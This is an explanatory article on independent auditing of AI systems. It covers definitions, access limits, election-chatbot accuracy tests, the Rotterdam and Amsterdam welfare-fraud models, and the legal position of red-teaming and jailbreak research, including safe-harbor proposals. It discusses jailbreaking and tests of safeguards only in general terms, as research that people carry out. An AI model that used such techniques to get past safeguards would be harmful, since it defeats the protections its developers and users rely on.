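# Independent auditing of AI systems: access, standards and metrics

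## What an AI audit is and who carries one out

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organization that builds or runs it, against a stated claim or criterion and reports a conclusion. Newsrooms, university laboratories, nonprofit groups, government institutes and hired firms carry out these audits. Audited systems include software that ranks job applicants, the feed that picks videos for a teenager on TikTok, and general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Audits are routine in finance, healthcare and food safety, but Birhane, Steed and colleagues observed in *AI auditing* (2024) that they are fairly new to AI and lead less reliably to changes in what they examine. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field, cataloged 438 individuals and 189 organizations that audit algorithms or do closely related work.

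### The parts of an audit

An audit starts from a claim or criterion, which may be a law, a company's promise, a numerical threshold or a norm that the auditor spells out. The auditor then gathers evidence, judges whether the evidence meets the criterion, and reports the conclusion to people who can use it.

A recent audit of what chatbots tell people about abortion law has all four. The computer scientist Danaé Metaxa described it in an interview, Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026). Metaxa's group first compiled the law of every US state, by procedure, week of pregnancy and exception. The group needed this record as the criterion for judging whether chatbot answers were correct. For evidence, it collected thousands of answers to questions that real people might ask. The answers were right about 78 percent of the time on average across the 50 states, ranging from 44 percent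 in North Dakota to 99 percent in Vermont. Accuracy was lowest where the law was most restrictive. The group reported the result at a computing conference.

Birhane and colleagues add two conditions. The auditor must be operationally separate from the team that built the system, and the work must aim, openly or implicitly, to hold somebody accountable. They therefore excluded from their review many academic papers that measure fairness in the abstract, as well as studies of hypothetical models that researchers trained for the purpose.

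Evaluation, red teaming and certification resemble auditing but are distinct from it. An evaluation is a single test or measurement, such as a score on a fixed set of questions (a benchmark). Its result becomes evidence in an audit when someone compares it with a claim. In red teaming, people attack a system to find its flaws. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, distinguishes two uses of the term. Red teams looking for unforeseen harms need a broad mix of testers who are free to choose their own approach, while those testing a particular safeguard need specialists with definitions and a protocol. Certification is a decision to issue a certificate or mark, as Underwriters Laboratories does for consumer products. An audit can provide the basis for that decision, but many audits describe a harm without giving a pass or fail result.

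Of the practices related to auditing, a company's own review is the hardest to classify. Its staff can see more than anyone else, and Birhane and colleagues would accept an in-house team as auditors if it were independent enough of the engineers. Bogen ranks such reviews lowest for independence, because the company decides which questions its staff may ask and which answers are shared outside the company. She also cites research finding that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own tests.

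### What the auditor is looking at

A modern AI product such as ChatGPT has several layers, most of which an auditor cannot see, though people talk about testing it as if it were one object.

The model at the base of an AI system is a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that turns an input into an output. The company usually adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the user does not normally see, before the user's words. Safeguards include training that makes the model refuse certain requests, filters that screen inputs and outputs, and monitoring for misuse. The model may also have tools, such as web search, a place to run code, or a memory of earlier conversations. People use the system through a chat product, while programs send queries directly through an interface called an API, often without the chat product's system prompt and tools. Some products also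 pass each question to one of several models, and the user may never learn which one answered.

When an AI product refuses an auditor's dangerous request, the cause may be the model's training, an instruction in the system prompt, or a filter on the output, and the auditor may be unable to tell which from the outside. The refusal is therefore evidence about the product as a whole, but only weak evidence about the underlying model. Testing the model through the API, on the other hand, may not show how the app behaves for the public. Users often reach a "filtered" model, as *Under the radar?* (2024) from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, puts it. The institute warns that even small changes to an application can alter its behavior unpredictably and may override safety features.

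The layers also change. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of the test. This is why Bogen asks auditors to state which version of a system they examined.

An auditor who tests only the formula behind a system that scores people can miss how others use the scores. A child welfare agency's risk score, for example, affects families through caseworkers. Birhane and colleagues call studies that include this wider setting "ecosystem audits". One of their examples relied on workshops with front-line workers and affected families.

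### Who audits, and what they can see

The main distinction between AI audits is whether the auditee, the company or agency whose system is being examined, has agreed to the audit. Without that agreement the audit is uninvited, and the auditor usually works from public products or public records. If the auditee has agreed, the audit is commissioned, and the auditee often pays for it. Birhane and colleagues make a similar distinction based on whether there is a contract, but they call the two kinds "external" and "internal", so they count an outside consultancy hired by the auditee as an internal auditor.

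| Auditor | Usual footing | Can normally see | Normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsrooms | Uninvited | Public products, public records, sources willing to talk | Unreleased systems, internal test results |
| Academics | Mostly uninvited | Public products and APIs, open datasets, data from volunteers | Internal logs, the reasons behind an output |
| Nonprofit evaluators and advocates | Either | Public products; under an agreement, sometimes early versions and internal documents | Whatever the agreement leaves out |
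| Government institutes | By agreement with the developer | Models before release, sometimes their written reasoning and internal documents | Much of how the company governs itself |
| Accounting, consulting and security firms | Commissioned | Documents, staff and systems named in the contract | Anything outside the contract |

Uninvited auditors choose their own questions and publish what they like. In the Gender Shades study, academics compared the error rates of commercial face-analysis systems across combinations of gender and skin tone. Bogen reports that the researchers credit their use of one defined measure with getting three major providers to shrink the gaps substantially. According to Birhane and colleagues, a *Financial Times* investigation led Microsoft to discontinue a dataset of celebrity faces. They also credit Foxglove, a British legal nonprofit, with helping to reverse the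 use of an algorithm to grade A-level students.

These auditors cannot look inside the system, so they need indirect methods. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes two common ones: automated accounts that imitate users, and human volunteers. It also notes that such audits are hard to reproduce and that their results may not stay valid for long. These audits usually happen after a product's release, because outsiders can rarely test it earlier, when problems would be easiest to fix.

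Commissioned auditors can get earlier and deeper access to AI systems. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. They also report that such access is rare, and that most outside evaluators of the leading models get only the access an ordinary user has.

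Audits conducted at a company's invitation have their own drawbacks, and the terms matter a great deal. Bogen compares two audits of hiring software, both of which checked the vendor's claims about bias. HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA, then required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report, which did not disclose how far HireVue had influenced the wording of the findings. Academics who audited pymetrics published their contract and protocol, and the contract barred the company from editing or withholding findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticized the pymetrics audit for apparent conflicts of interest.

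Some audits are hard to classify. Meta agreed to have an outside reviewer audit its advertising system only under legal pressure, as part of a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department in a housing discrimination case. Meta could propose the reviewer, but the government had to either consent or take the choice to court.

### Sabre, an early case

Outsiders were checking commercial software for bias long before chatbots. In 1960 American Airlines launched Sabre, a reservation computer developed with IBM, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States used its terminals to book flights on most airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes how employees at American learned that agents tended to choose the first flight listed. A group inside the company then practiced what it called "screen science", picking sorting rules that favored the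 features of American's flights. Agents and competitors noticed that the top result was often an American flight that took much longer and cost more than the alternatives.

Rival airlines compiled data on the pattern, and the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created" the system. In 1984 the Board required operators of reservation systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to order flights and how much weight they gave each one.

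Metaxa counts the rivals' work among the earliest known AI audits. "Audit" is a fair description, though "AI" is a stretch. The airlines had records from outside that showed a pattern, but it took Crandall's testimony to explain it. The auditors were independent of American, but as its rivals they had a stake in the findings.

### Two meanings of one word

The word "audit" came to AI from social science and finance. In one type of social science audit study, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compare the replies, without the employers' knowledge or consent. Metaxa traces the audit study to the civil rights movement of the 1960s, while Sandvig and colleagues trace it to economists at the US housing department in the 1970s. In a financial audit, the company has to open its books.

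Current definitions of an AI audit follow one of two earlier traditions. Metaxa defines it as systematically probing a system without direct access to its internals. Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They use "frontier" to mean general-purpose AI no more than about a year behind the best. Taken literally, the two definitions hardly overlap, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) accepts both as conceptions of the same activity, with only the second requiring the developer's cooperation.

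Bogen thinks ambiguous terms have led people to expect the wrong things from one another, so she sorts the work along two scales rather than picking a definition. The first is scope. An exploratory inquiry looks for any harm; a structured one works through a set list of harms; a focused one takes a single harm, such as a system's effect on elections; and a specific one applies a defined measure or requirement. The second is independence, which is lower the more control the company has over the questions and the findings. Gender Shades would count as specific and highly independent, while Bogen puts both hiring audits in the middle for independence. The scales are good for describing an audit, but they have no cut-off below which an exercise is too thin to be called one.

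Brundage and colleagues count a review as an audit only if it is done by an outsider with inside access, which they consider necessary for trustworthy conclusions. They argue that a company knows its own systems but has a stake in the verdict. Outsiders may have no stake, but public information seldom reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some dangerous systems may never reach the public. By this standard, they wrote in January 2026, frontier AI auditing "does not yet exist". They nevertheless count a review by the evaluation group METR, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, among the first audits at the lowest of their proposed assurance levels, which grade how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

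The argument is strong for claims about what a company does, such as whether it ran the tests it describes or protects its models from theft, because outsiders can't check those by chatting with the product. It is much weaker for claims about what a product tells the public, which Metaxa's group could check from outside. Brundage and colleagues accept that work without privileged access has value, and their glossary defines "audit" in general more broadly. So it seems better to use the word for both kinds and to ask whether each audit's access suits the claim being checked.

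The label "audit" has consequences. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on audits of forensic DNA software, warns of "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to an inadequate system.

### Twenty questions to a chatbot

Definitions of an AI audit differ on whether a reporter who asks a chatbot twenty questions and prints the answers has carried one out. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) extends the term to ordinary users who notice and probe harmful behavior in daily use, so she may well qualify. She does not meet Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI auditing, because she has seen nothing confidential. She does not meet the four-part definition either, because she has evidence and something like a report but no criterion and no judgment.

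She could turn it into a small audit with fairly little effort, even if she didn't call it that. She might choose twenty questions about voting in her county, get the correct answers from the election office beforehand, mark each reply, and publish the score with the date, the product and the exact wording of her questions.

How much a reporter's test of a chatbot can support depends on what she claims. A few queries can disprove a claim that something never happens. Google had stated publicly that it would never hard-code its own services to the top of its search results, but Sandvig and colleagues recount that a researcher named Edelman searched for health terms and found Google Health first every time. An error rate is harder to establish. A chatbot that gets one question in seven wrong will still answer twenty randomly chosen questions correctly about 5 percent of the time, so even a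 perfect score is compatible with a substantial error rate. Personalization makes this harder because answers may differ between accounts, and Sandvig and colleagues call for systematic statistical work wherever the harm lies in a pattern. The reporter can safely write that the chatbot gave her the wrong closing time for a polling place, but she would need many more questions and more than one account to write that it often misinforms voters.

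## What journalists can establish from outside

In January 2024 Proof News, a small nonprofit newsroom that the investigative journalist Julia Angwin had just founded, ran a test much like the reporter's twenty questions, but with a few more questions and far more people to mark the answers. It worked with the scholar Alondra Nelson and a research laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in a collaboration called the AI Democracy Projects. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports the findings, describes the method in detail and frankly lists its weaknesses, so a reader can follow the audit from the first idea to publication.

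### An election test, step by step

In the Reuters Institute interview *Julia Angwin fears the public sphere is about to get worse*, Angwin said that her newsroom begins with a testable hypothesis rather than a story. The hypothesis here was that AI models "cannot consistently produce accurate, useful, and fair information" about elections. A few bad answers would confirm that, so the frequency of bad answers was more informative.

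For its prompts, the team wanted factual questions that a voter might ask, with no tricks. It took many from the FAQ and "common misconceptions" pages of local election offices and from recent local controversies. The people marking the answers wrote others. Each question was about a place whose rules someone in the room knew.

The team's software used APIs to send each question to five models at once: Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. The team accessed GPT-4 and Claude through their makers and the other three through outside hosting services. When signing up, it disclosed that it planned to run tests. Because a model may word its answer differently each time, the software displayed one fixed set of answers on a shared screen for everyone to judge.

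The raters were more than 40 state and local election officials, AI researchers, election scholars and journalists, who met at Columbia University for a day. They worked in nine teams of two to six. Each team looked up the facts, then voted on whether an answer was inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased. An answer counted as inaccurate if it gave misleading or untrue information. Raters could see which company's model had produced each answer, and they voted by voice or show of hands in front of their teammates.

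An answer failed on a criterion if more than half of the team voted against it. The teams covered 27 questions, but two models' answers to one question never loaded, leaving 26 questions and 130 answers. Majorities rated 51 percent of the answers inaccurate, 40 percent harmful, 38 percent incomplete and 13 percent biased. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of inaccurate answers, at 19 percent. Claude's rate was nearly 50 percent, and the rates for Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral were above 60 percent.

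Many of the errors could have kept someone from voting. Four of the five models told Nevadans they had to register weeks before the election, although the state allows registration on election day. When asked where to vote in 19121, a zip code in a mostly Black part of Philadelphia, Gemini replied that no voting precinct had that code. No model correctly stated that Texas bars voters from wearing MAGA hats at the polls.

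Before publication, the team sent each company its own model's answers, the ratings and the definitions used for them. Mistral never replied, and only Meta disputed the method. The team then put every question, answer and rating on GitHub, a public site for sharing code and data, where skeptics can rate the answers again. All five models have long since been replaced, so the scores don't measure today's chatbots.

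### The margin of error

The margin of error for a percentage drawn from a random sample depends mainly on the size of the sample. The usual formula for a 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share observed and n is the number of answers. For 51 percent of 130 answers, the margin is about 9 percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 42 to 60 percent. Each model answered only 26 of the questions, so a rate near one half for a single model has a margin of about 19 points.

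Chance is unlikely to explain some of the larger differences between models. GPT-4 got about 5 of its 26 answers wrong, while Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral each got at least 16 wrong. As Angwin and colleagues wrote, the order of the bottom three is not meaningful.

Even these margins understate the uncertainty, because the formula holds only if the questions are a random sample of everything voters ask. Nobody outside the companies has a list of those questions to sample from. A team that picks its questions from misconceptions pages and local disputes may end up with harder ones than voters usually ask, or just different ones. Asking a thousand questions chosen in the same way would shrink the calculated margin without making the sample more representative.

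The 130 answers were also not independent of one another. All five models answered each question, and when one model gets a rule wrong, the others are likely to get it wrong too, as happened with Nevada's. Seven of the 26 questions were versions of "Where do I vote in this zip code?" Statisticians allow for clusters of answers to the same question by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the 130 answers would be equivalent to about 59 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 9 points to 13.

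Human judgment adds uncertainty that no sampling formula covers. The share of inaccurate answers is 51 percent if a majority of raters must judge an answer inaccurate, and 63 percent if one rater is enough. That gap is larger than the sampling margin. The test is therefore good evidence that these models often got plain election questions wrong, but rather weak evidence for any exact rate.

A second test that October had stricter marking but was also small. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* describes how the AI Democracy Projects and the fact-checking group Factchequeado put 25 questions about voting in Arizona to five models, in English and in Spanish. Two fact-checkers marked each answer, and a third broke ties. They found inaccuracies in 52 percent of the Spanish answers and 43 percent of the English ones. If the two sets of 125 answers were independent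 random samples, the margin of error on that nine-point gap would be about 12 points. Using the same questions in both languages should narrow the margin somewhat, but the gap alone is weak evidence that the models do worse in Spanish.

The individual answers are more persuasive. For example, when asked in Spanish what a "federal only" voter is, a term from Arizona law, Llama 3 described how voting works in Mexico.

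### Which product did they test?

Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, said that testing through APIs had made the January analysis "meaningless". He wrote that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would use Meta AI, a chatbot then available only inside WhatsApp and Instagram. He added that when Meta gave Meta AI the same prompts, most responses directed users to authoritative information from state election offices. Google made a milder complaint, noting that the team had reached Gemini through a third party instead of the consumer app.

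Angwin and colleagues replied that software developers build apps and websites on these APIs, so voters may be reading a model's answers without knowing it. Public chatbots such as Poe already used Llama 2. Researchers routinely compare models through APIs. Meta had also advertised Llama 2's safety testing when it released the model. The report listed testing through APIs among its limitations.

Both sides are partly right. The test shows what a developer would have got by passing a voter's question straight to Llama 2, but not what a voter would have read in WhatsApp, so the report's headline advice, "Don't Trust AI", goes further than the evidence. Meta's description, "meaningless", also goes too far, since Meta was offering Llama 2 to developers for building products. Meta based its rebuttal on its own test, summarizing the results as a "majority" without giving a count.

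The difference between access routes could well have changed the scores. GPT-4 did well on the zip code questions because it declined to list polling places and linked to official sources. A chatbot that sent most users to the election office would probably have scored about as well.

A few weeks later Aaron Gordon, a reporter at the same newsroom, encountered the problem while testing something else. In Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, he recounts asking Claude whether climate change is a hoax. Through the API, Claude answered that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides", but the chatbot at claude.ai flatly rejected the hoax claim.

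Gordon then tried a sample prompt from Anthropic's library for developers, in which an official offers a journalist a bribe to bury a corruption story. The API version declined to advise on the bribe. Anthropic updated the API while he was reporting, and the newer version recommended refusing the money. The chatbot also rejected the bribe, but suggested the journalist might offer the official a chance to resign quietly before publication. Gordon counted three different answers from what he took to be the same model.

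Gordon's comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. A model can answer the same question differently on two tries, so a single answer by each route cannot show that the route caused the difference. He saw a similar split on other simple questions about climate and the environment, which somewhat strengthens the evidence. A firm result would require asking each question many times by each route and recording the exact model version behind each answer.

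The companies confirmed that using a model through a chatbot differs from using it through an API. Anthropic had begun testing a pop-up that directed users who asked its chatbot about elections to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting guide, and it said the pop-up would not appear through the API. A promise about the chatbot may therefore not protect people who use the same model through another company's app.

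Auditors can use the chat page instead, though this takes some work. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot this way around the 2024 European and American elections, and worked with the Dutch public television program Nieuwsuur on some of the tests. For small tests they typed each prompt by hand, and they advise using a private browser window and a new conversation every time. For Copilot they built software that entered 100 election questions in ten languages, twice each, and collected the replies.

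The researchers counted refusals rather than errors, to see how evenly Microsoft blocked answers about elections, apparently through a layer added on top of the model. Copilot blocked 93 percent of the prompts about the European election in English and 23 percent in Greek. When the researchers returned three months later with a smaller set of questions, the English rate had fallen from 90 percent to 30. An auditor who queried only the underlying model would have missed this layer. Tools that collect answers automatically from a chat page are slow to build, though, and using them may breach the site's terms of service, which exposes the tester to legal risk.

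For *What's Up With ChatGPT?*, Proof News later tested five consumer products too. Reporters presented them with five debunked election claims, and ChatGPT did not identify any of the claims as false.

### Getting hold of the system itself

Outsiders can test a chatbot by typing in questions, but they cannot ask a welfare department to score an invented person. Lighthouse Reports, a European investigative newsroom, therefore tried to obtain the scoring systems themselves by sending more than a hundred public records requests to governments across Europe. It made the most progress in Rotterdam.

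Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, reports that the model combined 315 inputs, including age, gender, skill in Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city picked the highest-ranked people for investigation, on average 1,000 of them. The consulting firm Accenture, which had helped to build the model, promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" in a white paper, and the reporters set out to test that claim.

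Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) describes how reporters got the model from Rotterdam. The city released the source code early on but withheld the model file, which calculates the scores, arguing that fraudsters could use it to game the system. The reporters answered that the most influential input was age, which nobody can change. The dispute lasted a year and reached an appeal hearing. Days later, the city agreed to hand over the file.

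Rotterdam refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent the reporters charts summarizing each input instead. The reporters found the real records, without names or postcodes, accidentally included in the code behind the charts. After consulting lawyers and privacy experts, they decided to keep the data for the analysis and delete it after publication.

With the model file, the journalists could run experiments. They made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to "man" and everyone in the other to "woman", and compared the scores. They repeated this for other traits, counting a person as flagged if the score fell in the range of the top tenth. The same people were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged when their Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to good.

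The reporters could also use the method to separate the effect of a trait from the effects of other traits that often accompany it. Parents appeared above the high-risk line about 1.7 times as often as expected from their share of the data. When the reporters changed only the entry for children, giving everyone one child, the figure was 1.09. Most of the effect therefore came from other things parents tend to have in common, such as a past relationship.

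The journalists could show that the model scored some groups higher. They couldn't show whether it was wrong about those groups more often, because they had no record of which people in the data had actually committed fraud. The data also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880.

Outside academics reviewed the method before and after the experiment, and the city had three weeks to respond. The city accepted the overall findings and said that its own tests had suggested the same, and that it had stopped using the model in 2021 for that reason.

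Amsterdam was much more forthcoming. When Lighthouse asked for its records in January 2023, the city complied at once. It was still developing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. The city had consulted experts and welfare recipients, tested for bias, and left gender and nationality out of the model's 15 inputs, and it believed the result was fair.

European privacy law kept Amsterdam from sharing the records of real applicants with journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the two sides worked around this. The journalists designed the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned only totals. For each group, the totals showed how many people the model had rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly passed and wrongly passed, which was the information missing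 in Rotterdam.

The figures for the first version of the model show why the city and its critics could argue about fairness in good faith.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among people whose applications needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
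| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but on the last, its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. If the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, closing one of these gaps tends to open another. Amsterdam chose to equalize the second measure, the burden of wrongful investigation, by changing how much weight each past case had in training. Most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants then disappeared on test data.

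Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, reports that the correction did not last when Smart Check was tested in a live pilot in 2023. Across nearly 1,600 applications, the model was now biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals. Part of this reversal may be chance, because splitting that many applications by group and outcome leaves fairly small numbers to compare. But the model also flagged more people than intended and chose no better than caseworkers did, and the city ended the pilot that November. The journalists also found a bias against applicants with children, which Amsterdam had never checked for.

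Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, to its knowledge, this arrangement was the first of its kind. The journalists depended on the city, and officials could have sent them false totals. They saw no sign of this, and the numbers largely matched the city's internal reports. They were more worried that Amsterdam could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it re-ran parts of its analysis.

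### Strengths and limits

The election test used models already on sale, so the team needed nobody's permission to run or repeat it. Meta could object, but could not stop the test or edit the report. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information* reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI had not improved their models' performance when the team asked the same questions again in mid-March 2024. Publicity sometimes prompts changes that a private complaint might not. After the Spanish test, Anthropic said it had adjusted its systems so that more election questions in Spanish would bring up the TurboVote notice.

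Outside testers can measure an AI system's behavior much better than they can explain it. Reviewers unanimously accepted all five models' answers to only one of the 26 voter questions, which came from an imagined voter who feared that the 2020 election had been stolen. Angwin and colleagues suggested that the companies might have put special safeguards around that subject. This is plausible, but good training data could have produced the same answers. Stanusch and colleagues measured a drop in Copilot's refusals but could not determine the cause, and Microsoft did not explain it.

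Journalists cannot tell how many voters received a wrong answer, because AI companies do not release the questions people ask. They also cannot check whether a company's own staff had already found the same fault.

Records requests to public bodies can fill some of these gaps, but they yield more from bodies that are willing to disclose. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to give Lighthouse that level of access, and Amsterdam opened its files when it was confident in its model. The systems that journalists have been able to examine closely may therefore be better than those they have not seen.

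## Permission to test: terms of service, the law and safe harbor

To question GPT-4 and Claude, the researchers in the 2024 election test needed accounts, which AI companies can close. Users agree to terms of service, which normally include a usage policy listing what they may not ask for. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of most leading developers prohibited much of the research that exposes flaws, such as jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model's safeguards fail).

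Asking a model plain questions about polling places doesn't break the provider's usage policy, but testing its safeguards usually does, because the tester has to ask for something the policy forbids. One study tested adversarial prompts in 13 "forbidden scenarios" drawn from OpenAI's usage policy, including malware and fraud.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot judge how common or justified the suspensions were. They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who tested whether Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. He soon lost hundreds of dollars in unrefunded subscriptions,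 and the company blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. In its terms, Midjourney warns users who knowingly infringe copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

A ban can disrupt much more than one test, since a researcher's other projects often depend on the same account. This is one reason so much of the research uses Meta's Llama models, which people can download and run on their own machines. But downloaded models also come with terms, and Meta's license for Llama 2 ends if someone uses the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

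### Computer-misuse law

The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, or to obtain information by exceeding authorized access. Companies can also sue under it. For auditors, the main uncertainty has been whether violating a website's terms of service counts as exceeding authorized access.

Two rulings have made that reading much less likely. Researchers including Christian Sandvig, the lead author of *Auditing Algorithms*, sued the government because they wanted to test housing and hiring websites for discrimination with fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court held that breaking those terms would not be a crime under the Act. That ruling does not bind other courts, but a year later the Supreme Court narrowed the statute nationwide in *Van Buren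 v. United States*. A police sergeant had taken money to search a license plate database, a use his department prohibited. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database. It did not decide whether a contract or policy can by itself put part of a computer off limits.

A researcher who uses a valid account to ask a chatbot a forbidden question is therefore in a fairly strong legal position, but a ban weakens it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorization when it kept using Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A suspended tester who returns under another name takes a similar risk.

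Private suits under the Act also require a loss. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, note that the court in *Van Buren* read "loss" narrowly, as technological harm such as corrupted files, so bad publicity would not qualify. A company can still sue for breach of contract, and it can close the researcher's account without going to court.

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers research into security flaws, and a model's false answer about voter registration may not count as one. The policy also does not stop companies from making accusations. In 2024 OpenAI alleged, in seeking to have *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit dismissed, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

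### The request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for temporary exemptions. In the round that ended in October 2024, a petitioner asked the Office to exempt research on bias in generative AI. Academics and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, asked the Office to widen the exemption to "trustworthiness" research on many kinds of harmful output. Two groups that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that such a purpose had practically no limit.

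The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives reasons for the refusal that are surprisingly favorable to researchers. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, found that the research probably did not infringe copyright. She recommended against the exemption because Section 1201 was not causing the researchers' problems. They had complained of account requirements, query limits and the threat of suspension. These all come from companies' control over services that run on their own computers, and an exemption would not oblige a company to reopen an account.

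The Register also thought Section 1201 was unlikely to cover the research at all. It was unclear whether someone prompting a hosted chatbot ever gains access to a copyrighted program. The disc-protection groups had themselves argued that defeating a model's guardrails gives no additional access to the underlying work.

The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted the recommendation in full. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had supported an exemption. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the Copyright Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, told reporters that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" and that the refusal was not a judgment on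 the research itself.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the Register's reasoning as good news because it clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* agrees that the legal risk fell, but says an exemption would have lowered it further. That seems right, because a court would probably give weight to the Register's view that a violation is unlikely, but would not have to adopt it.

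The next round has begun, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets December 7, 2026 as the deadline for the first comments on ten proposed classes of exemption. The Register plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for medical device repair, so the exemption for good-faith security research should continue until 2030.

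### What a safe harbor would promise

If the Register is right, the main obstacle is the companies' own rules, and companies could remove it without a new law. Longpre and colleagues ask them to do so by offering a safe harbor, which consists of two voluntary commitments to people who test in good faith.

The legal half of the safe harbor is a company's promise not to threaten or sue anyone whose research follows its vulnerability disclosure policy (its published rules for testing and reporting flaws). The company would make no claim under Section 1201 and would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It would waive any terms of service that prohibit the research, but only for that research. If someone else sued, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

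The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize good-faith researchers, and would not restrict a study because it was against the company's interests. It would run an access program with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals. It would offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspended, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalized.

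In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covers, avoid disrupting the service or harming its users, and stop at once if they came upon other people's private data. They would also have to report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The confidentiality period comes from computer security, where early publication can help attackers, and it suits journalism less well. A newsroom that found a chatbot giving out wrong voter registration deadlines three weeks before an election would need to publish before the 90 days were up. An AI safe harbor would need a shorter period, or none, for errors that nobody can exploit.

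Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven developers in early 2024 and found that most existing safe harbors covered only traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account. Their proposal covers any behavior of the model, including outputs that the usage policy bans. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider removing that discretion the most important condition of the proposal's legal half, because a company could otherwise withdraw the protection when it dislikes a finding.

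| Developer | What it offered outside testers | Appeals process found | Known to have suspended researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbor for security and some model safety research | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Payments for reporting security flaws | No | No |
| Anthropic | Safe harbor for security research, at its own discretion | No | Yes |
| Inflection | No safe harbor | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Safe harbor for security research, at its own discretion | No | No |
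| Midjourney | No safe harbor | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Permission for stress tests and adversarial attacks, without an explicit legal promise | No | No |

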